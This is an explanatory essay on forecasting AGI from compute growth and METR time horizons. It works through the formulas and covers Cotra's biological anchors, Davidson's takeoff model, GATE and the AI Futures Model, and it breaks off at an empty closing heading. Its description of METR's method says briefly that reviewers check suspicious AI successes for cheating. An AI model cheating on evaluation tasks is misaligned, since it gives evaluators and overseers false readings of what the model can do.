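# Forecasting AGI when key inputs are guesses: judgement in compute-based timeline models

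## How a compute-based forecast arrives at a date

Compute-based forecasting estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches skilled humans at virtually all cognitive work, will arrive. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system and how fast the computation available to AI developers is growing, then works out the year in which they will have enough. The best-known early example is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which drew on brains and evolution to estimate the computation needed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the central estimates from models of this kind fell in the 2030s, as did those from prediction markets.

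The choice of milestone can move a forecast's date by decades. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Several older forecasts instead predict the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In a survey of AI researchers that the RAND review cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

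### The shared arithmetic

Forecasters measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and training compute is the number of operations performed while a model learns from data. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 5,000 times as much, or a difference of 3.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

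Counting operations alone understates the change, because developers also learn to do more with each one. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that achieves the same result with less compute. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) includes better training data in algorithmic progress, as well as better algorithms. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. A developer with four times the compute of the reference year, and methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. The compute requirement is the effective compute that a forecaster assumes is enough to reach AGI or another chosen milestone.

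If effective compute grows by a constant factor *m* each year, then after *T* years it equals today's amount times *m*ᵀ. Set that equal to the requirement, take logarithms, and the basic formula follows:

years to arrival = log₁₀(compute required ÷ compute now) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

As an example with invented inputs, suppose AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, a gap of six orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers close the gap in 6 years. Fourfold growth adds only about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so they would need about 10 years. Suppose also that the forecaster could be wrong about the requirement by a factor of 100 either way. The gap is then between four and eight orders of magnitude, which would take 4 to 8 years to close at tenfold growth.

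A hundredfold error in the gap shifts the forecast by only two years because the formula takes the gap's logarithm. Errors in the growth rate matter more because they lengthen or shorten the whole wait. In the example, reducing growth from tenfold to fourfold delays arrival about as much as making the requirement 10,000 times larger.

The growth rate is a product of several rates. Astral Codex Ten reproduces a breakdown by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to put growth in compute at 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic progress at 3.0-fold, for a total of about 10.7-fold after rounding. Cotra's earlier forecast assumed much slower algorithmic progress, and its total was roughly 3.6-fold. The invented millionfold gap would take about 6 years to close at Crox's rate and about 11 at Cotra's.

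### Inputs that forecasters can measure

Outsiders can estimate chip supply, spending and training compute from evidence such as shipments, company revenues, building permits and satellite images of data centres. The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, and *Data Insights* (2026). The right-hand column converts each rate to the unit used in the formula. "Frontier" models are the most advanced of their time.

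| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 0.60 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 0.48 |

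Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. The growth figures are also reasonably consistent. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49-fold, training compute should increase about 5.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's count of operations gives 5-fold growth, though the rates do not all cover the same years.

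Even "measured" quantities involve some estimation. To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 based on the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform, so a million chips with 2.3 times the H100's peak count as 2.3 million. For training compute, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year. If methods did not improve, closing a millionfold gap would take 7.7 years at the fastest rate in that interval and 10 years at the slowest.

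A forecast also depends on which compute it counts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with about $500 million of that going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A forecast that tracks only final training runs therefore covers a small share of research and development compute, and it will be misleading if that share changes.

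The larger difficulty is that these are measurements of the past. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of chips sold has lately grown 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find it statistically significant. Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while if leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips or run them for longer, but both have limits. According to Epoch AI's analysis of who uses AI compute, once the top companies hold a much larger share, their growth will depend on total chip production, and capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's study of training times finds that the length of runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year and that runs beyond about nine months make little economic sense. Developers would reach that limit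 around 2027 on current trends, though they could respond by training on more chips at once.

Data centres under construction offer some guidance for the next year or two, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest known site today. Beyond that, the forecaster has to decide how long the trend will last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that fivefold annual growth until 2030 would allow training runs with roughly 3,000 times today's compute. That figure depends on the growth continuing, which is a judgement about investors, power supplies and chip factories.

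### Algorithmic progress, which they infer

Researchers infer how efficient the field's methods are from finished models, because they can't measure it directly. For each model, they need an estimate of its training compute, a score for its capability and a release date. In the simplest version, they choose a level of capability and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls across successive models. As Ho explains, developers often keep training compute secret, and models soon reach the top of most benchmarks (standard tests), so each trend line may be based on only a few data points.

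Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50, and about ninefold when it counts only the models with the best algorithms of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of two- to sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases its 60-fold estimate on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. Ho's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though Ho admits that it might change from day to day.

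That interval affects the forecast date much more than the one around training compute. If compute grows at the measured rate of fivefold a year, the invented millionfold gap closes in 6 years with twofold annual algorithmic progress, 3.5 years with tenfold and 2.5 years with fiftyfold.

Effective compute may also be less well defined than the formula requires. Multiplying compute by a single efficiency gain makes sense only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training LSTMs, an older model design, alongside Transformers, the design behind modern language models. In Ho's comparison, drawn from the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If gains rise with scale like this, some of the progress credited to new ideas comes from applying a few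 old ones in larger training runs, and slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates their result across five further orders of magnitude. The evidence is suggestive, and it is a reason to distrust any forecast that treats compute growth and algorithmic progress as independent.

### Inputs that nobody has measured directly

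Nobody has trained an AGI, so the compute required to train one is unknown. The values in the biological anchors report range from 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP, according to Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts. If compute grew tenfold each year, going from the lowest value to the highest would take 28 years.

Forecasters must also choose the shape of the curve beyond the data. The basic formula assumes a constant growth rate, and small departures from it add up. In the earlier example, the gap is six orders of magnitude and developers gain one in the first year. That first year is the same whether the rate then stays constant, rises or falls. At a constant rate, developers close the gap in 6 years. If the rate rises by a quarter each year, they close it in a little over 4. If it falls by a fifth each year, the gains never total more than five orders of magnitude, so the gap never closes.

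The same problem arises for forecasts that track what AI can do instead of how much compute its training takes. They usually measure the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this. METR pays professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, and not how long the AI works. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any office worker's day of work, because METR's tasks are self-contained and cleaner than most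 real jobs.

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between today's horizon and the one assumed to be enough, then multiplies by the time each doubling takes. This replaces the FLOP requirement with another assumed threshold. Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not do so reliably above 16 hours, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

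Finally, AI systems may speed up the work of the people who improve them. If they do, the growth rate depends on how advanced AI already is, and a single division no longer gives the date. Companies hold most of the direct evidence on the size of this effect. Anthropic gave METR a high degree of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

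### Exact sums on uncertain inputs

A spreadsheet can calculate an arrival date to the month, however uncertain its inputs. In an older Epoch AI model, the Direct Approach, judgement enters before that calculation begins. The method gives an upper bound on the compute requirement. Epoch AI's researchers thought the true figure was probably lower, by no more than a few orders of magnitude, so they shrank the distribution by a factor of 5/7 around 10²⁵ FLOP. Under that rule, a requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰, which brings the date forward by two years if compute grows tenfold each year. The adjustment may well be sensible, and the researchers stated it openly, but the number 5/7 does not come from any dataset, and every later step depends on it. Past results cannot show whether such choices tend to be good because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate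 against.

Forecasters and their critics disagree about what to do when key inputs are guesses. Some favour a full model that represents each step, with the guesses published so that others can change them. Others favour a short formula with few inputs, so that readers can see which guess determines the date. A third group thinks nobody should rely on these models for a date until someone has validated them.

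## The case for a full model with openly guessed inputs

People make plans that depend on when AGI will arrive, however poor the forecasts are. A government deciding how quickly to write AI rules is relying on some expected date, even if nobody there has written it down. Forecasters who build full models want to write that date down, along with every assumption behind it, including the guesses. The AI Futures Project makes this case in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The same group published *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027.

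The group's members base their views on AGI on many arguments and trends, which they find hard to combine without a quantitative framework. A model lets them combine these openly, so other people can see which assumptions matter most and dispute particular ones. It also makes new evidence easier to use, because a forecaster can replace a guess with a measurement and run the model again.

A simpler model still relies on guesses. A forecaster who extends METR's time-horizon trend at a constant rate has no input for AI speeding up AI research, or for a slowdown in chip production or hiring, and so assumes that neither will change the trend. Both assumptions may be right, or their errors may cancel out, but leaving a factor out doesn't reduce the uncertainty about it.

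Every added guess is another chance to be wrong, so people who build full models guess a range for each uncertain input instead of a single number. They then run the model many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. If they are very unsure about an input, the range of forecast dates widens. This works only if the input ranges reflect how unsure the forecaster is, and people often make their ranges too narrow. Still, a wide range at least records the forecaster's doubt about a factor, which a formula that omits the factor can't do.

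### Two forerunners

Leaving out relevant factors can shift a forecast by years. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), kept Cotra's probability distribution for the compute requirement but modelled the economics in more detail. The median year for AGI moved from 2053 to 2043 because of larger spending on the biggest training run, AI's own contribution to research, and the possibility of using huge amounts of computation to run trained AI systems.

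Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably automate the task within a year if they made it a priority. The model divides the economy, hardware research and software research into tasks. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives each of the three an equation that turns capital, labour and effective compute into output, which determines what is available in the next time step. More effective compute lets AI do more of the research tasks, which speeds up research and so produces more effective compute.

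If AI takes over half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, so output at least doubles. In general, automating a fraction *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit total output. Under Davidson's best guess about this bottleneck, automating half the tasks raises output at most about eightfold.

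All of this depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do 100% of tasks than to do 20%. Nobody has measured that gap, so Davidson collected whatever evidence might bear on it:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude.
- In humans, a 10% larger brain goes with roughly five extra IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", as Davidson puts it, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points, which implies a gap of one or two orders of magnitude.
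- Companies may find it awkward to automate part of a job. AI that is good enough to be worth the trouble might then be close to doing the whole job, which implies a smaller gap.
- Some tasks may require training on problems that take months instead of seconds, which implies a gap of more than five.

Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible. Davidson acknowledges that the evidence is weak, and the IQ comparison seems especially shaky because AI systems don't have the same mix of strengths as people. But a reader who rejects that comparison can see roughly how the estimate would change without it.

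A forecaster who adds only some of the missing factors can end up further from the full model's answer than one who adds none. If human investment alone increases effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, simple division gives eight years to close the gap. Modelling investment more carefully, with extra bottlenecks, raises this to about 12 years. Letting AI automate research then lowers it to about 5, and the median of the Monte Carlo simulation is about 3. This supports including every factor that matters, but it is also a reason for caution about the full model, because the next factor someone adds could move the answer just as far.

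Epoch AI took the approach further in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI development and the world economy. One module turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into a share of automated tasks, and a third calculates how automation affects output, some of which goes back into AI investment. Users can change the inputs on a website, including the compute requirement and how well AI can substitute for human labour. The paper lists what the model leaves out, such as the supply of training data and new tasks that may appear as old ones disappear.

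Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the assumptions do. It recommends the model mainly for studying broad patterns and calls its numerical predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". The AI Futures Project nonetheless reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. It also notes that the Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 with Davidson's original settings, but gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s after an update for faster growth in compute and algorithmic progress.

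### Stage 1 of the AI Futures Model: automating coding

The AI Futures Project released a model in December 2025. It kept the idea that automation grows with effective compute, but estimated the requirement from AI's performance on tasks instead of from the human brain. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters, or numbers that someone has to supply, in the AI Futures model. The developers describe the model's results in three stages, though the same equations apply in all of them.

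The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the comments under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum copy of their announcement, the developers explained how they estimate when it will arrive. They work out the effective compute that went with each time horizon in METR's record, then extend that relationship to the time horizon they think an Automated Coder needs. They treat the effective compute at that point as the amount required.

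They then draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. They set the curve to reach 100% at the required level, and choose its slope to match their estimate of today's uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. As the simulation runs, AI does more of the coding, which speeds up research, so effective compute reaches the requirement sooner than it would with human labour alone. Slower growth in chips or staff delays that point.

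The past time horizons and compute figures in this stage are measured. Today's uplift is estimated from patchy evidence. Future growth in compute and staff is a projection, and the time horizon an Automated Coder needs is a guess.

The group's earlier model shows how wide that last guess can be. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is a more demanding milestone, at which AI does the coding of a company's best engineer far faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland thought it would need a time horizon of 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic's central guess was six weeks. At their median doubling time of 4.5 months, the time horizon would take about five years to grow from the bottom of Lifland's interval to the top.

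The newer model didn't settle how long a horizon is needed. In the announcement, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Kwa objected in the comments that even three years was far more than AI would need to automate most coding. One of the developers agreed that 125 years, a value discussed there, was excessive, and had chosen a lower one for that reason.

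Another guessed input is whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described how he set the number for this. He wrote down how hard he thought it would be to get from one time horizon to another, without checking what his answers implied for the curve. He then chose the value that best matched his answers, giving some weight to its fit with past data. Not checking the implications makes it harder for a forecaster to steer towards a date they already believe in, but it doesn't make the intuitions accurate. METR reports that changing this number alone can move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

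### Stage 2: automating research taste

An Automated Coder can build any experiment researchers ask for, but it may not be good at deciding which ones are worth running. The developers call that skill research taste, and their definition also covers setting research directions and learning from results. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all of a company's human AI researchers unnecessary.

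The model calculates the speed of research from this product:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on both coding labour and experiment compute. Adding coders helps less and less if compute stays the same. By default, the model also assumes that coders get in one another's way, so quadrupling their number only doubles their useful output. Lifland recalled in the interview that unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15-fold. Kwa's summary of the model gives the developers' 90% interval for that figure as 2 to 201.

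Taste has no such bottleneck, at least at first, because doubling it doubles the value of every experiment. In the model, the median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best researcher in a thousand has a taste of 3.7. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own. The company's average taste rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, then faster as AI overtakes the best.

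The developers had some evidence for these numbers, but most of it was indirect. They asked people how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than the median ones, and how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute. To estimate how quickly AI's taste will improve, they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills. One check on the assumed spread of taste among researchers used a survey with 12 responses, which the developers said to take "with a huge grain of salt".

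Surveys like these are better than nothing, since people who work in AI research have seen good and bad research choices. But they record opinions about human researchers, and the model uses them to predict AI. The developers also had to estimate how much research taste an Automated Coder will have when it arrives. The model extends the same curve beyond the best humans. Kwa calculated that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have ideas roughly 50 times as good, but had no idea whether that was realistic.

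### Stage 3: self-improvement

Once AI does all the research, the question is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Better software gives AI better research taste, which speeds up research. It also uses up the easier ideas, which slows research down. The developers describe these effects with two numbers:

- *m* is how many orders of magnitude research taste rises for each order of magnitude of software efficiency.
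- *β* is how many orders of magnitude of accumulated research it takes to gain one order of magnitude of software efficiency.

Suppose research taste improves while compute and coding stay fixed. If *S* is software efficiency, better taste multiplies the speed of research by *S*ᵐ and harder ideas divide it by *S*ᵝ. The growth rate is therefore proportional to *S*ᵐ⁻ᵝ, so growth accelerates if *m* > *β* and slows if *m* < *β*.

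The same reasoning gives the length of each doubling of AI's effect on research speed compared with the one before:

ratio of successive doubling times = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

Lifland's median settings put *m* at about 0.25 and *β* at about 0.32, so the ratio is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But the two numbers are close, so small changes can reverse the result. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, the doublings get shorter. Even when they get longer, AI can improve quickly because compute also grows in the full model.

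The evidence for *β* is better than the evidence for *m*. The developers start the simulation in the 2010s and choose *β* to fit the progress that followed. The value of *m* comes from survey answers about human researchers, combined with the speed at which AI passed through the human range in other fields. Both values must hold when AI research runs without human researchers, which nobody has observed.

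The milestones at the end of this stage involve more guesswork. The developers define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. To estimate when AI will reach that milestone, or the earlier one of matching top experts at these tasks, they have to convert skill at AI research into skill at everything else, a conversion they call "very rough". Kokotajlo considers this the best available model of the process but trusts it less for this stage than for the arrival of the Automated Coder. He expects arguments about how to model self-improvement to matter more than new evidence about any one number.

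### What the forecasters admit

The developers warn in their announcement that readers should not trust the model completely, and that only some of its values come from data while "the rest are intuitive guesses". Readers who disagree can enter their own numbers on the project's website. The developers also disagree with each other. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo noted that he and Lifland prefer different settings. A reader had described the project's forecast as moving from 2027 to 2031, but Kokotajlo said his own had moved from 2027 to 2029.

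Lifland and Jurkovic published the original *AI 2027* timelines forecast with a table giving their estimate for each input and their reasoning. Readers who studied the table could see that today's time horizon came from METR and that the required time horizon was the authors' guess. The summary made this less plain, and critics complained that the presentation made the forecast look more rigorous than it was. In December 2025, eight months after publication, the authors added a disclaimer below the summary that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty". They regard that judgement as necessary because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively".

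Holden Karnofsky had made a similar admission in 2021, in a series of essays that introduced Cotra's estimates to general readers. He pointed out that an election forecaster can compare hundreds of polls with past results, whereas forecasting transformative AI "needs to rely more on intuition, guesswork and judgment". He still thought such forecasting was worth doing. In January 2020, anyone who extended the growth in case numbers could see the danger of a pandemic, even though few people felt that one was coming. Trends in computing might give a similar warning about AI before its abilities looked alarming.

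Lifland told AXRP that reliance on intuition is "an unavoidable problem currently". He thinks it will remain one until forecasters find a trend that most of them would extend in roughly the same way, and agree on what its levels mean.

Publishing the details has helped the group find and explain its mistakes. The April 2025 code wrongly estimated AI's effect on research between the present and the arrival of the superhuman coder. In the group's example, AI should have sped up progress 1.87-fold at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06-fold. The error made the median forecast about nine months earlier.

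When the group replaced the old model, it could also say where the change in its forecast came from. With median settings, the superhuman coder moved back by about five years, to December 2031:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| New estimates for various inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
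| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

A forecaster working from intuition alone couldn't have produced that table. But improvements to the model changed the group's views more than all the new evidence since April. This is less reassuring, because the structure of a model is also a judgement, and readers can't change it with a slider. Kwa found the number of inputs "a bit overwhelming" and noted that readers have to trust both the people who estimated them and the way those people built the model. The developers replied that a few inputs matter much more than the rest, and that the website puts the five most important ones first.

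### Adjusting the result afterwards

These forecasters all publish a second, "all-things-considered" forecast, which gives their own view after adjusting the model's output for whatever they think it gets wrong. Davidson "eye-ball adjusted" the results of the Full Takeoff Model in 2023, and Lifland did much the same with the AI Futures Model in December 2025.

| Forecast | Model's result | Final view |
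|---|---|---|
| Davidson: years from 20% to 100% automation, median | 2.9 | 3 |
| Davidson: the same, 90th percentile | 12.5 | 20 |
| Lifland: arrival of the Automated Coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland: the same, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland: chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |

Lifland gave two main reasons for moving the median back by about a year and a half. One was that the model probably contains mistakes nobody has found yet. The other was that the model assumes progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, whereas Lifland suspected that a shortage of good data would slow progress a little.

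Lifland had made the same kind of adjustment before. One version of the group's earlier model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. By the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, and the errors in the earlier model suggest he was right to expect some. But no superhuman coder had arrived, so he was comparing one forecast with another. He made a smaller allowance for mistakes in the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

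For the period after the Automated Coder, Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction. He raised his estimate of the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could add computing power. He applied the argument for full models to his own model, estimating the effect of the missing factors by hand because they would probably have sped up progress.

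Anyone who adjusts a model like this could adjust it until it agrees with what they already believed. Publishing both numbers helps, because readers can see that judgement added a year and a half to Lifland's median and ignore it if they want. It is harder to tell how much judgement went into the inputs.

The model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away. He thought his intuition was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model. He didn't trust the model much either, but he trusted no other single method more. He also looked at a simple extrapolation of AI companies' revenue, which pointed to the early 2030s. He kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

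The project moved its forecasts to earlier dates in updates during 2026, so the dates from December 2025 no longer represent its views. Kokotajlo had expected to move towards earlier dates, partly because of private information that he couldn't share. Readers couldn't check that information, although they could change every number on the project's website.

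## The case for a short formula with few inputs

A reader who disagrees with the AI Futures Model's date can change any of its 33 inputs, but can't easily see which of them produced that date. With so many inputs, a forecaster can also make dozens of small, defensible choices and, without meaning to, arrive at the date they expected all along.

The alternative is to extrapolate one measured quantity until it reaches a chosen threshold. This takes three numbers, which are the quantity's current value, its growth rate and the threshold. Anyone can redo the calculation on a calculator and work out how many months a disagreement about each number would move the forecast. The forecaster can't get a different date without changing one of the three numbers, and readers will notice the change.

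A short formula can account for inputs it doesn't list, because a trend measured over several years already includes the effects of more chips, more staff, better algorithms and whatever help AI gave. A forecaster can extend the trend without knowing how much each contributed. This requires one large but easily stated assumption, that these factors together will keep producing the same growth.

A short formula also gives a value for next year, so its user can find out quickly that something is wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. In January 2026 the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24, in case growth had sped up. Less than two months later METR estimated a horizon of about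 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Because the formula had so few inputs, the doubling time was the obvious one to check.

### Extending the time horizon

Most short forecasts of this kind start from METR's time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises how people use them, quotes the AI Futures Project calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

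Some details of how METR measures horizons matter for forecasting. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times in which skilled people succeeded. It then runs each AI six times on every task, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. The curve that relates success to human time has two parameters:

log-odds of success = *b* × log₂(*H* ÷ *t*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *H* is the AI's 50% horizon, and *b* describes how sharply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. They are zero when *t* equals *H*, so success and failure are equally likely. That 50% chance is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed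 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The forecast date then comes from counting doublings:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table applies these figures to three thresholds, measured in working hours. The last column instead uses a seven-month doubling time, close to the long-run trend that METR first published.

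| Threshold for the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 3.6 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 | 18 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 | 67 |

At the current pace, AI would reach the one-month threshold around August 2027 and the ten-year threshold in the second half of 2029. Making the threshold 120 times longer therefore delays the date by about two years. The strongest point in the formula's favour is that people can disagree widely about how long a horizon is enough and still roughly agree on the date, if growth stays this fast.

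Whether the trend will continue is a guess. METR's original paper, from March 2025, estimated that the time horizon doubled every six to seven months and extrapolated that to a one-month horizon in 2030. The same threshold now falls in 2027, because growth turned out to be faster than the long-run trend. The new rate may not last either. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, would by then take up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. The post still gave a median of three years to AGI. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet, since their doubling time of 3.6 months is also about tenfold a year.

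### How long a horizon is enough?

Measuring today's AI isn't enough to determine what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic guesses six weeks and Lifland guesses ten years, a difference of 6.3 doublings. Covering that difference would take 23 months at November's pace, or 44 months if the time horizon doubles every seven months.

Forecasters also change their minds about the threshold. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo cut his threshold for the Automated Coder from three years to one, citing "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because METR's revised trend was faster and new models had stayed on it. Lifland shortened his to 4.5. We can use the short formula to compare the effects of Kokotajlo's two changes. If he had started with ten doublings to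 go (an invented number), the wait would have been 55 months. The new doubling time, which rests mostly on data, reduces it to 40. The new threshold, which rests on an impression of one model, removes about 6 more.

In the full model, these changes and a few smaller ones moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group also had evidence from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release. It seems reasonable for a forecaster to lower the threshold after seeing AI do unexpectedly good work. But a new AI model that both raises the measured horizon and lowers the threshold counts twice, and nobody has a rule for how much to lower the threshold.

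A deeper problem with long thresholds is that a forecaster who picks three years is guessing a number for a quantity that nobody has fully defined. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the time-horizon work, explained in a January note for METR (2026) that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that an AI can do three years of work with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. METR had no tasks that involved going back and forth with a person, so, as Kwa put it, "there is no right answer" as to which is meant.

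### 50% and 80% horizons

Kokotajlo's thresholds are for the 80% horizon, but the 27 hours in November's figures is a 50% horizon, so comparing them directly would give too early a date. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is the task length at which *b* × log₂(*H* ÷ *t*) equals about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If it were a fifth as long, to take an invented ratio, an AI would need 2.3 more doublings to reach the same threshold at 80% than at 50%, which would take about 8 months at November's pace.

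According to METR, the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so a forecaster can use the same doubling time for both. This similarity is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the 80% horizon follows from the fitted values of *H* and *b*, and METR warns in a note that it is not an independent estimate. If an AI improves only on tasks where it used to succeed a fifth of the time, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon may fall even though the AI has not got worse at any task.

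Even an 80% horizon sets too low a standard for some jobs, which are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

### Errors in the measured inputs

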